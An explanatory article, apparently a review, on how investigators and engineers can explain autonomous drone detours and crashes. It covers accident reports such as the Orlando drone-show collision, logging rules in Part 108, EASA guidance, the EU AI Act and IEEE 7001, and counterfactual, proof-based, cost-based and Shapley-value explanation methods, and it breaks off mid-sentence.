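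The software's own log would contain the same error as the rationale, as with the false obstacle over the open field. The second drone's log would seem to confirm the landing, but that drone was the same model and could have the same fault. A height from satellite positioning or a squat switch that had not closed would be a better check.

Satellite positions can be wrong too. In March 2025, one of 540 drones in a show at Durham, England, climbed out of its permitted area to 196 metres. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reports that the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer all attributed the accident to vibration, possibly from a worn motor, which had produced incorrect estimates of both satellite position and altitude. A log of those estimates would therefore not reliably show where the drone was.

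The records of another British crash that month had a gap at the opposite end of the action chain. A Tekever AR3 on a training flight at Aberporth, Wales, suddenly pitched down and hit the ground. According to the AAIB, the system recorded the commands from the ground and the demands sent to the servos, the small motors that move the control surfaces, but not the positions the servos reached. The manufacturer concluded that a servo had most probably failed, but a record of those positions would have been more direct evidence.

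### A misplaced boundary in Orlando

In a drone light show, software on the ground plans each drone's flight path, and the operator sends the paths to the drones before take-off. An explanation of a show drone's movement therefore has to include the files and settings it received.

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew about 500 Uvify IFO drones, each weighing just over two pounds, above Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several collided soon after take-off. One flew into the crowd and seriously injured a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery.

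The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a rushed preparation. About five drones failed to accept the launch data, and the crew did not get all 500 on the network until about five minutes before showtime. They restarted the fleet and removed two aircraft that still had faults. At lift-off, the layers of drones rose unevenly. The operator later found that nobody had sent the launch file containing the final flight paths.

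The operator's logs revealed two more errors. The show was rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the hard geofence, a virtual boundary for the drones, too close to the audience. The fence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. Together these errors made the safety area smaller than the company's rules allowed.

The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) says the NTSB found that the flight area was misaligned by 59 feet and that the pilot had failed to update the geofence before take-off. The 59-foot figure is compatible with the other measurement of the misalignment, 7 degrees, because rotating a show by that angle moves a point 480 feet from the centre of rotation by about 59 feet.

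The NTSB also used flight data to reconstruct the path of the drone that hit the boy. During a flight of less than a minute, it climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and started to descend after its system detected an impact. It reached 66 miles per hour before crossing the geofence, and its last recorded speed was about 45 miles per hour.

This record could mislead an investigator who doesn't have the intended settings to compare it with. A drone can log that it is inside its geofence when the fence is in the wrong place. To find the error, someone has to compare the boundary on the drone with the one the operator meant to use. A comparison could also have revealed the missing launch file. If the ground computer and each drone had saved a hash of the file, software could have found the mismatch before take-off.

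Some records were lost. The NTSB did not travel to the scene, so it relied heavily on what others had collected. It received memory cards from about 42 drones that the operator had recovered, and the police recovered one more drone. Another five had probably sunk in the lake.

The drones' data also could not show why the pilot made the decisions he did. In interviews, he acknowledged that waiting another 5 to 10 minutes and running through the checklist again might have made the difference. He kept the show going after the collisions because he judged that stopping it could create more hazards. According to FOX 35 Orlando, Sky Elements accepted the findings and now requires a second certified pilot, independent checks of the show's settings and locks on those settings.

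### Events that may leave no public record

Most unexplained manoeuvres will never have an investigation as thorough as Orlando's. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, and landed with damaged propellers. Amazon reported the incident and the FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING. A detour that damages nothing is even less likely to lead to a public report.

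The FAA and the NTSB may both investigate a more serious crash. In November 2026, an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reported that federal regulators had started an investigation. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) named both agencies.

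The NTSB's regulations require operators to preserve any existing flight recordings after an accident they must report. Whether the drone had to make recordings depends on the rules for its design and operation.

### The FAA's Part 108

All three US cases happened under older rules. The Tolleson drones flew as cargo aircraft with an FAA exemption, the Pendleton drone flew under general flight rules, and the Orlando show had a waiver from the rules for small drones. The FAA is now preparing a single set of rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's visual line of sight.

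The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) set out the proposal on 7 August 2025. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), it would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including payload, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground. Operators would need an FAA permit or certificate.

The proposal would require a record of every flight. Crowell & Moring's *landmark proposed rule may open american skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* describes these records only as detailed. The trade publication DRONELIFE (2025) lists flight paths, crew, maintenance, incidents and training. "Flight path" could mean the planned route, the flown track or both. An investigator needs both to identify a detour.

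As DRONELIFE describes it, Part 108 would require operators to record positions, but not to save the map the planner used, the directions it rejected or its reason for turning. If the Tolleson drones had flown under such a rule, the required records might still not have resolved the question of detection.

The final rule may not be much more specific. In July 2026 Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said it would be very close to the public proposal and that the department wanted to avoid tying operators to particular technologies, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. This would leave room for different planners, but it makes the rule unlikely to include a detailed list of planner data.

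Part 108 could also change what counts as an adequate explanation. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* says that, in some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. If a drone stayed on course as a light aircraft approached, its track could be the same whether it had failed to detect the aircraft or had correctly applied its right of way, so investigators would have to ask which had happened.

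The FAA missed its first deadline for proposing the rule, which was in September 2024. It took comments until October 2025, and a Department of Transportation notice, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, later reopened the comment period on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to one another. The final text went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there at the start of December. The legal deadline for publishing it was 7 December, according to AVweb.

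### European guidance on explainable AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has dealt with explanations more directly. In March 2024 it issued the second edition of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, which gives developers objectives to meet when they seek approval for a system.

One objective is to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight, along with its interactions with the user. Developers must also provide a way to retrieve the data. To explain a drone's detour, the developer would probably have to save the planner's inputs and decisions as well as the track.

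A separate group of objectives covers explanations for the system's users. These explanations should be clear, timely and valid. EASA therefore expects developers to preserve evidence for investigators and to give users reasons. The two groups may need different amounts of detail, since a remote pilot might need one sentence within a second, whereas an investigator can spend weeks on the evidence.

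The paper is guidance and does not bind anyone by itself. It covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. A delivery drone that chooses and flies its own detours, without a person supervising each choice, would probably belong in Level 3, which is for more advanced automation.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal on AI trustworthiness, and invited comments until February 2026. It contains general specifications for AI in aviation, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas. Drone operators therefore could not treat the first proposal as a final list of data to record.

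### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act leaves most developers to decide which events serve that purpose, so even where Article 12 applies, it does not expressly require the logs to include the reasons for a planner's decisions.

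Article 12 does not apply directly to most drones under European aviation law. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections, and only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 12, apply to products under Section B. That section includes Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law, as far as it covers the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft. The Act itself therefore requires no record of these drones' positions, decisions or reasons.

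The logging requirement could still apply to drones through aviation law. The Act amended Regulation 2018/1139 so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12 on logging, into account when it writes certain rules on AI safety components. But "take into account" gives the Commission some freedom over the details. This duty does not cover the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, which is in another part of the Act.

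Other AI systems on the same aircraft can come under the Act because of how they are used. If police use a drone's camera to identify people remotely by their faces, for example, that use makes the identification system high-risk. Article 12 requires its log to record at least the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could learn from this log whom the system matched, but the log doesn't have to include anything about the drone's change of course.

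### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, approved in 2021 by the standards body of the engineering association IEEE. Alan Winfield, who co-proposed the ethical black box, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard defines transparency as communicating information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the person receiving it.

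Different people need different information, so the standard has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A drone that keeps excellent logs but cannot answer an operator's question can therefore score high for investigators and low for users.

For users, the lowest levels involve manuals and training. At level 3, the user can ask the system to explain what it has just done, for example by pressing a "Why did you do that?" button. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, such as a crane standing on a drone's route.

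The investigators' scale starts with basic records of events and, at higher levels, adds records of the system's decisions and the reasons for them. Of the texts discussed here, IEEE 7001 most explicitly separates a record of what a system did from a record of why. But the standard does not set one compulsory level for all drones. A buyer or regulator can specify the levels it wants, and an assessor can use the same scales to rate an existing system.

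An operator could ask for a high level in a contract without waiting for Part 108 or the European rules. The contract would also need a test of the answers, because a drone with the Oregon fault could respond immediately to the "why" button but wrongly report that it had landed.

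## How can the cause of a detour be found when the planner can be run again?

In the example record, a gust hit the drone and occupied cells appeared in the map before the drone turned, so the order of events doesn't show which one caused the turn. The cells appeared closer in time to the turn, but the gust could still be the cause, because a drone can take several tenths of a second to respond to wind.

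*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of how robots explain themselves, uses three levels of causal knowledge proposed by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. The lowest is association, such as noticing that drones often turn after gusts. The second is intervention, such as exposing a drone to a gust and watching what it does. The third is counterfactual, such as asking whether this drone would have turned on this flight if there had been no gust. A log alone supports only association. An investigator can't repeat the flight, but can often repeat the planner's calculation with something changed.

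### Running the planner again

The investigator first needs a contrastive question, such as "why this rather than that?" In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) write such a question as why(A, B), where A is what happened (the fact) and B is the alternative (the foil). A and B must concern the same variable, and they can't both be true. In the example record, A could be the safe waypoint (66, 4, 10) and B the desired waypoint (70, 0, 10).

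The answer depends on the foil, the path the drone could have taken instead. "Why did the drone go left?" could mean why it didn't fly straight on, which the occupied cells explain, or why it went left rather than over the top, which the cost weights explain.

A counterfactual re-run means running the same software again with one input changed, to see whether the action changes. For the example record, the procedure is:

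1. Restore everything the planner had at 12.45 seconds, including the map version, the drone's position and velocity, the goal, the cost weights and the planner's own code.
2. Run the planner without changing anything. It should return (66, 4, 10) again. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the software is different, and the later steps prove nothing.
3. Change one factor, for example by marking the occupied cells at x = 66 as free.
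4. Plan again and compare the new path with the old one. The investigator should decide beforehand what counts as the same path, such as staying within half a metre of it.

If the planner returns (70, 0, 10) once the cells are free, the cells caused the detour. If it still returns (66, 4, 10) after the investigator removes the gust, the gust did not cause it.

Removing a gust from the rerun is harder than deleting the wind estimate. The gust may have changed the drone's position and velocity, which the planner uses, so the investigator needs a model of how wind moves the aircraft. Removing a tree is similarly difficult because the trunk hid whatever was behind it, and the log has no readings from there. If the planner treats unseen space as blocked, it may still avoid the area after the investigator deletes the tree.

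An explanation of this kind depends on accurate logged inputs and on re-running the same software that flew. Suppose engineers increased the obstacle cost after the flight, and the investigator uses the new weights by mistake. A re-run with unchanged inputs may still return the right waypoint, because the tree blocks the straight route under both sets of weights. But when the investigator removes the tree from the inputs, the planner may steer around a bush that the drone would have ignored during the flight. A re-run would also repeat any error in the logged inputs, such as the false reading over the open field.

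Some planners draw random numbers, so two runs with identical inputs can differ by chance. Others choose between several equally good plans. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. An "existential" one is the smallest change to a planning problem that allows at least one plan with the desired property, and a "universal" one is the smallest change that gives every valid plan that property. Deleting a tree might make the straight route possible while leaving a curved route equally valid. In that case, one re-run that produces a curve doesn't show that the tree was irrelevant. Their work is theoretical, and they find that computing such a change is often about as hard as computing a plan.

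### When either of two obstacles is enough

Suppose that the example flight has two obstacles on the straight route, a tree at x = 66 and a lamp post at x = 68. If the investigator removes only one of them, the other still blocks the way. Testing one factor at a time would therefore suggest that neither obstacle caused the detour.

The table compares this case with one in which the tree and the post stand on either side of the route, and the gap between them is slightly too narrow for the drone.

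| Obstacles left in the map | Both across the route | One on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and post | detour | detour |
| Post only | detour | straight |
| Tree only | detour | straight |
| Neither | straight | straight |

If both obstacles are across the route, an accurate rationale would be "A tree and a lamp post each blocked the route." If there is one on each side, it would be "The gap between a tree and a lamp post was too narrow." The flown track and the result of removing everything at once could be the same in both cases, but the two middle rows differ.

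The usual solution is to try changing every factor alone, then every pair, then every group of three, stopping when a change produces the foil. The number of runs grows quickly. With 20 obstacles, there are 20 single removals, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If each plan takes 50 milliseconds, these take 1 second, 9.5 seconds and 57 seconds. Grouping occupied cells into objects first helps, because 500 separate cells would make 124,750 pairs.

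Love and colleagues use this kind of search. In one of their examples, a variable is true only if two others are both true, and both are false. Changing only one of them to true leaves the variable false, so the search tries pairs and returns the two together. Their plain-language explanation is that the variable was false because the first was false and the second was false. A reader could take this to mean that both had to be false, when one would have been enough.

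Their search also stops at the smallest set of changes that restores the straight route, so it can miss the answer an operator wants. If one of the factors is the setting that turns on obstacle avoidance, switching it off is enough, and the search ends before it tests the tree and the post as a pair. A variable such as "route blocked" would have the same effect. The operator can then ask, "Why was the route blocked rather than clear?", or the developer can limit the search to obstacles.

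### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a common way of organising a robot's decisions. At regular intervals, the software sends a signal called a tick from the root down through the branches. Each leaf either checks a condition or carries out an action. A sequence node runs its children from left to right as long as they succeed, while a fallback node tries them in the same order until one succeeds.

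A simple tree for a drone could have a fallback node at the root. Its first child is a sequence that checks the condition "Is the route clear?" and then runs "Fly to the desired waypoint". Its second child is the action "Fly round". When the route is blocked, the condition fails, so the sequence fails without running "Fly to the desired waypoint". The fallback node then runs "Fly round".

Love and colleagues wrote software that turns a tree like this into a causal model. For every node, the model has one variable for whether the node ran and another for the status it returned. Action nodes have a third, for the action they chose. Many of the causal links come from the tree's structure, since "Fly round" can run only if the sequence to its left has failed. Engineers have to supply the rest, including which variables each leaf reads and changes, and how those variables affect one another.

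The robot logs every state change and the result of every node as it works. To answer a question, the software replays the log up to the relevant moment and keeps only the variables that could have influenced the fact. It then sets one of them to a different value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. This operation is written Do(X = x). If the foil results, the software has found an explanation. In the drone's tree, Do(route clear = true) makes the drone fly to its desired waypoint, so the explanation would be "The drone flew round because the route was not clear. If it had been clear, the drone would have flown straight on."

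To test the method, the researchers ran a simulated robot twice, changing one starting value between runs. They asked the software why the robot's behaviour first differed and checked whether its answers included the changed value. In 1,800 such comparisons on randomly generated trees, the change affected the robot's behaviour 687 times, and the software found the changed value every time, in less than 0.4 seconds. A larger test used a simulated robot that gives people memory exercises, with 33 nodes in its tree and 26 state variables. The software found the changed value in all 196 cases where the behaviour differed, taking half a second on average.

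This perfect record shows that the software works, but it may not carry over to real robots. The search tries every candidate in a model built from the simulation's own rules, and an engineer's model of a real robot could be wrong. Love and colleagues point out that if the model lacks a link between two variables, the search can miss a true cause. Their method also requires that the same inputs always give the same result, so they fixed the random seed in the memory exercise.

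There can also be too many answers to be useful. The memory-exercise robot gave about 10 explanations per question on average, and as many as 37. One way to shorten the list is to keep only the factors that someone can change. Peddi and Bezzo (2021) did this for a wheeled robot designed to stay out of people's way, in *Interpretable Run-Time Prediction and Planning in Co-Robotic Environments*. Their software separates the factors that the robot controls, its speed and lane, from those that depend on the person. A drone operator might want a similar list that includes the speed limit and the cost weights but leaves out the tree.

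Love and colleagues also asked two language models to explain the same decisions, using the memory-exercise data. The models included the changed value in only 6 to 53 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and the prompt. With the simpler prompt, the smaller model named variables that did not exist in 188 of 190 answers. Both models were small enough to run on a desktop computer, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current models. The researchers also acknowledge that a better-designed system might do better.

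None of these tests involved a drone. In a drone's behaviour tree, the route planner would probably be a leaf, and the software would have to run it again for many of the changes it tried. The largest search in the memory exercise tried 545 changes. If each change required a new plan and each plan took 50 milliseconds, the search would take about 27 seconds. That is acceptable when investigating a crash, but too slow for a remote pilot deciding whether to intervene.

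### Traces of beliefs, goals and plans

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes explaining decisions from a trace of how the software reached them. The design uses a belief-desire-intention agent. The agent's beliefs are logical statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Engineers write the agent's plans in advance, and new beliefs can make it switch plans.

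Luckcuck and colleagues use the example of a rover that measures radiation at a series of waypoints in a nuclear waste store. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the agent interprets sensor data as an obstacle, so it sends the rover to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why the rover went to C rather than B, the software follows the trace back from the new plan to the belief that triggered it, and from there to the sensor data. The explanation is that the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B, and that the rover isn't supposed to collide with obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding an image of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check it.

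A trace and a re-run can lead to different conclusions about the cause of a detour. Suppose an area of high radiation, which the rover should also avoid, lay further along the route to B. If the obstacle triggered the new plan first, the trace would contain only the obstacle. A re-run without the obstacle would still end in a detour because of the radiation. So the obstacle triggered the change, but removing it would not have let the rover reach B.

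The proposal includes a "dry-run", which is similar to a re-run, for questions about actions the robot has not taken. For example, a safety inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The software gives the agent that instruction without moving the rover, and finds that the plan fails because X is too close to a storage drum. A drone operator could use the same function to ask about a route before take-off.

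Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system, so they have no results for its accuracy or speed. Their design also requires every component to send its information, or at least a copy of it, to one central program. On a drone with separate computers for the planner and the autopilot, developers would have to add those connections. The trace also gives little information about why an image classifier reported an obstacle, because the design leaves such tasks to separate components that may use neural networks.

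### Proofs from a logic program

In a logic program, the explanation can come directly from the steps that produced the decision. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated drone. s(CASP) is a system for answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can handle default assumptions and exceptions. Developers write rules, and the simulator adds facts about the drone's surroundings. When the drone needs an action, s(CASP) starts from a query and works backwards to find rules and facts that support an answer. This produces a proof tree, which people can read as a justification.

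An invented rule for a detour might be:

`go_left :- blocked(ahead), not blocked(left).`

This means "go left if the way ahead is blocked and the program cannot prove that the left is blocked". Given the fact `blocked(ahead)`, the proof has one branch containing that fact and another containing a failed attempt to prove `blocked(left)`. That attempt fails whether the camera showed open air on the left or never covered that side, so a rationale that translated this branch as "the left was clear" would be unjustified. s(CASP) also has a stronger form of negation, which a developer could use to require positive evidence that the left is clear.

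Kimbrell and colleagues tested the drone in a simulated city, where it completed all five of its tasks: identifying an object, checking a building for debris, finding vehicles in a prohibited area, spraying garden beds and delivering an object. They also tested parts of the program separately. The drone reached its target in all ten navigation scenarios, and the program selected the right next step in all ten of another set. In a further ten scenarios, the program correctly classified each of ten possible actions as allowed or not allowed.

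The program took about 1.3 seconds to choose each action. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel 6.5 metres in that time, so the method is better suited to choosing a task or a general route than to making a last-moment turn. The researchers say the delay may be too long for fast-moving hazards.

A proof guarantees only that the drone's action follows from the rules and facts, although the paper describes the drone's decisions as guaranteed to be correct and explainable. In these tests, the simulator supplied accurate facts. The tests measured whether the drone completed its tasks and how long it took, but not whether people understood the proofs.

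A proof may also not explain why the drone took one action rather than another. The program can find several suitable actions, each with its own proof, before the system selects one. The proof for going left would then not include the reason for going left rather than over the top. If no rule suggests an action, the program chooses from all the legal ones, and the proof shows only that the action was allowed. When a tree and a lamp post each block the way, a proof may use only one of them. To test for a second cause, the investigator would have to delete the fact about that obstacle and run the query again.

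### Costs that decide between routes

If the drone has logged the separate cost terms for each route, an investigator can subtract one route's costs from the other's. The earlier example had a cost of 3.1 for going left around a tree and 3.2 for going over it. Those totals might be made up as follows:

| Cost | Left | Over | Over minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 1.6 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Pitch | 0.0 | 2.2 | +2.2 |
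| Velocity | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Obstacle | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.2 | +0.1 |

The left route was better only on pitch cost. If the investigator reduces the weight on pitch by 5 per cent, the route over the tree has a cost of 3.09 and becomes the better choice. A good rationale would be that the drone went left because the planner penalised climbing, and that the decision was close.

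The comparison is harder when the planner has incomplete information. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024) deals with searches for a target whose location is uncertain. In one simulation, the planner's policy had a higher expected reward than a path suggested by a user, averaged over the target's possible locations. The user's path still earned more in that run, 334 against 270, but it relied on knowing where the target was. The explanation therefore compares what each option was expected to achieve on each goal, multiplied by that goal's weight. By the same reasoning, avoiding a doubtful patch of the map may have been a good choice for a drone even if the patch turns out to be empty.

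Sometimes the expectation is wrong. The post *explainable navigation under uncertainty* (2021) describes a robot looking for a goal in a building it has only partly seen. Its predictive model overestimated the chance that a classroom would lead to the goal. Developers could tell from the explanation that this estimate needed correcting.

### Working backwards from a path

Inverse optimisation starts with a path and finds costs that would make a planner choose it as the best. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, used it to answer the question "why is path A optimal, rather than B which I expected?" They worked with navigation meshes, maps that divide the ground into connected polygons. Their software looks for changes to the map that would make B the best path, and those changes form the explanation.

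Their methods were up to a thousand times faster than general-purpose search. In a user study, people found the explanations more satisfying than ones based only on costs, and understood the problem better with them. This suggests that an operator may learn more from "the drone would have flown straight on if this branch had not been there" than from a table of costs like the one above.

Other researchers have applied the idea to roads and rough ground. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) explain driving routes by the smallest set of changes to closures, one-way restrictions, speed limits and congestion. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* combines inverse optimisation with a shortest-path search to explain off-road vehicles' routes in terms of the terrain and what the vehicle can do.

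Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Why is My Route Different Today?*, ask which of today's closures and delays are enough to make a detour the best route. The answer includes obstructions that ruled out the second-best and third-best routes, which a list of every obstruction on the usual route would omit. Some of the obstructions on that list may also be irrelevant.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a direct road takes 100 minutes. The alternative is to take any of ten parallel roads and then cross a bridge, and each stage normally takes 49 minutes. Traffic slows each of the ten roads and the bridge to 51 minutes, so the alternative takes 102 minutes and the direct road is faster. Listing the ten slow roads would explain this, but so would citing the bridge alone. If only the bridge were delayed, every alternative would take 100 minutes, no faster than the direct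 road.

Finding the smallest such set exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large map. Schild and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem. For each road segment e, ℓₑ is the normal travel time, uₑ is today's time and wₑ is the time used in the explanation. The software chooses the values of w that

minimise Σ τₑ(wₑ − ℓₑ)

subject to

- ℓₑ ≤ wₑ ≤ uₑ for every segment
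- d_b − d_a ≤ wₑ for every segment from a point a to a point b
- d_b − d_a = wₑ for every segment on the detour.

The values d act as distances from the start, and the last two conditions ensure that no other route is shorter than the detour. The explanation includes every segment whose w is above its normal time, and the weights τ determine how strongly the software avoids including each segment.

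The researchers tested this on road maps of Washington State and Baden-Württemberg, Germany, with one or nine artificial closures on each trip. They also doubled the travel times on roads away from the routes to create irrelevant delays. In every valid test, the explanation contained only closed segments. In a harder test, they also slowed the open parts of the routes. There, a simpler method that lists every delay along the blocked routes always included open segments. Their method did so significantly less often. On a reduced map of the Seattle area, each explanation took 50 milliseconds to generate.

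A drone's occupancy map could be treated as the same kind of network, with the free cubes as points and each move to a neighbouring cube as a segment. A map of 2 million cubes with six neighbours each would have about 12 million segments, compared with 15.4 million in the Washington map. But nobody in these studies tried this on a drone, whose map can change several times a second.

Schild and colleagues' method can leave out the lamp post, because the tree alone is enough to keep the detour optimal. The search over removals would return both obstacles, since both must be gone before the drone flies straight. An operator who read only the first answer might cut down the tree and be surprised when the drone still takes a detour. Schild and colleagues' method can also add partial delays, so it might place half the necessary delay at the tree and half at the post, which would describe neither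 obstacle accurately.

### Constraints that bend a trajectory

Some planners adjust a smooth curve instead of searching a network. They minimise an undesirable quantity, such as sharp bending, while keeping within constraints, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. A constraint is active when the best path lies exactly at its limit.

Suppose a drone has to fly 20 metres straight ahead, and the planner can shift the middle of the path y metres to the left. The cost is f(y) = y², so without obstacles the best path has y = 0. If the drone must shift at least 3 metres to pass a tree on the left with enough clearance, the best left-hand path has y = 3 and a cost of 9.

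A Lagrange multiplier measures how strongly a constraint pushes against the cost. If each constraint has the form gᵢ(y) ≤ 0, the multipliers λᵢ satisfy

∇f + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0

at the best path. As *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) puts it in geometrical terms, the weighted constraint gradients cancel out the gradient of the cost. For the tree, g(y) = 3 − y, so 2y − λ = 0 and λ = 6. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that multipliers give insight into how sensitive the best cost is to changes in the constraints, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls this the "shadow-price" interpretation. Here, reducing the required clearance by 0.1 metres should save about 0.6. The exact saving is 9 − 2.9² = 0.59.

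An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero. For example, if a fence also keeps y below 8, it has no effect on a path at y = 3. The non-zero multipliers therefore show which constraints shaped the path, without a re-run. Some solvers calculate the multipliers anyway, so a drone could log them with little extra computation.

An investigator who relies on the multipliers can still miss a cause. Suppose a bush requires y to be at least 2. Its multiplier is zero because the tree already forces the drone further out, but without the tree, the drone would still detour by 2 metres. If the bush instead required 3 metres, like the tree, any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 6 would satisfy the equation. The solver might return 6 for the tree and 0 for the bush, or the reverse, although the two obstacles have the same effect. The investigator would have to remove the obstacles separately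 and then together, as with the tree and the lamp post.

Multipliers also describe only small changes to the path, so they can't explain why the drone passed the tree on the left rather than the right. Suppose a right-hand path needed a shift of only 2.5 metres. Its penalty would be 6.25 instead of 9, but a solver that starts with a curve on the left may settle on a left-hand path and never reach the better one. The drone would then have gone left because of where the solver started. The investigator would have to rerun the solver from a curve on the right to discover this.

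## How can a detour be explained when a neural network chose it?

An investigator can re-run a neural network much as they would a planner. With the same weights and inputs, including any information stored from earlier images, it will normally produce the same command. But a network has no obstacle list or cost terms from which the investigator can remove items. Researchers have tried estimating how much each input contributed to the command, searching for inputs that would have changed it, and fitting a simpler model that imitates the network.

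### A quadrotor steered by depth images

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) describes a well-known example of a neural network that steers a drone. The peer-reviewed version, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV autonomous path planning* (2021), has more than 200 citations. Ten times a second, the network receives a depth image and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, the drone's horizontal and vertical speed, and its turn rate. It outputs a horizontal speed, a vertical speed and a turn rate, which go to the flight controller as setpoints. It keeps no map and no memory of earlier images.

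The researchers trained the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. Each flight began at the centre of a 200-metre square scattered with stones, with the goal 70 metres away in a random direction. The reward rose as the drone approached the goal and fell when it came within 5 metres of an obstacle. After about 1,000 flights, the network succeeded in about 75 per cent of its tests. Because it failed the rest, a faithful explanation of its commands would sometimes have to give a bad reason.

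For a real flight, He and colleagues fixed the height at 5 metres, reduced the outputs to forward speed and turn rate, and retrained the network in another simulator with trees as obstacles. The retrained network again succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. The real drone then flew round a large tree to a goal about 35 metres behind it, although its commands oscillated more than in simulation. The paper's explanations come from simulated flights by the three-output network, so none of them explains the detour round the real tree.

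### Dividing a turn among the inputs

He and colleagues used feature attribution, which divides responsibility for a network's output among its inputs. Their method uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to share a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings.

Suppose a network's turn command is 0 with neither the depth image nor the goal direction, 0.6 with depth alone, 0.2 with the goal alone and 1.0 with both. To find the Shapley values, add the inputs one at a time in each possible order and average what each one contributes:

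| Order | Added by depth | Added by goal |
|---|---|---|
| Depth first | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Goal first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Depth therefore gets 0.7 and the goal 0.3, which add up to the full command. Removing only depth would lower the command by 0.8, and removing only the goal would lower it by 0.4. These drops add up to 1.2 because both include the 0.2 that the inputs produce only in combination. Shapley values split that 0.2 equally between the two inputs.

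For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

Φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where F is the set of all inputs, |F| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the example, it is ½ for both groups.

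Defining f(S), the output when the network has only some of its inputs, is difficult because most networks can't run with an input missing. He and colleagues define it as the network's average output when only the inputs in S are fixed. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022), which also used a simulated drone, describes it as the output of a model trained without the missing inputs. The number of groups is also a problem, since 20 inputs form more than a million.

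Both teams therefore used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation that compares the actual input with a reference input. It works backwards through the network, calculating how much each step's output changed per unit of change in that step's input. It then multiplies these ratios along each path from the network's output to an input.

He and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) to show DeepSHAP's advantage over gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change. If x rises from a reference of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the output stops rising once x reaches 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the input would get no responsibility. DeepSHAP divides the change in output by the change in input, (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, then multiplies this ratio by the input change of 2, which credits the input with the full output change of 1. Gradients can miss a cause in the same way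 when a drone is already turning as hard as it can. Moving the tree slightly closer doesn't change the turn, although the tree caused it.

### From numbers to a heat map and a phrase

An attribution for every pixel would be hard to read, so He and colleagues worked with patterns in the image instead. The network's image-processing layers produce a set of small maps, each with high values where a certain pattern appears. The network averages each map Aₖ into one number, and DeepSHAP gives that number a value φₖ. The heat map is then

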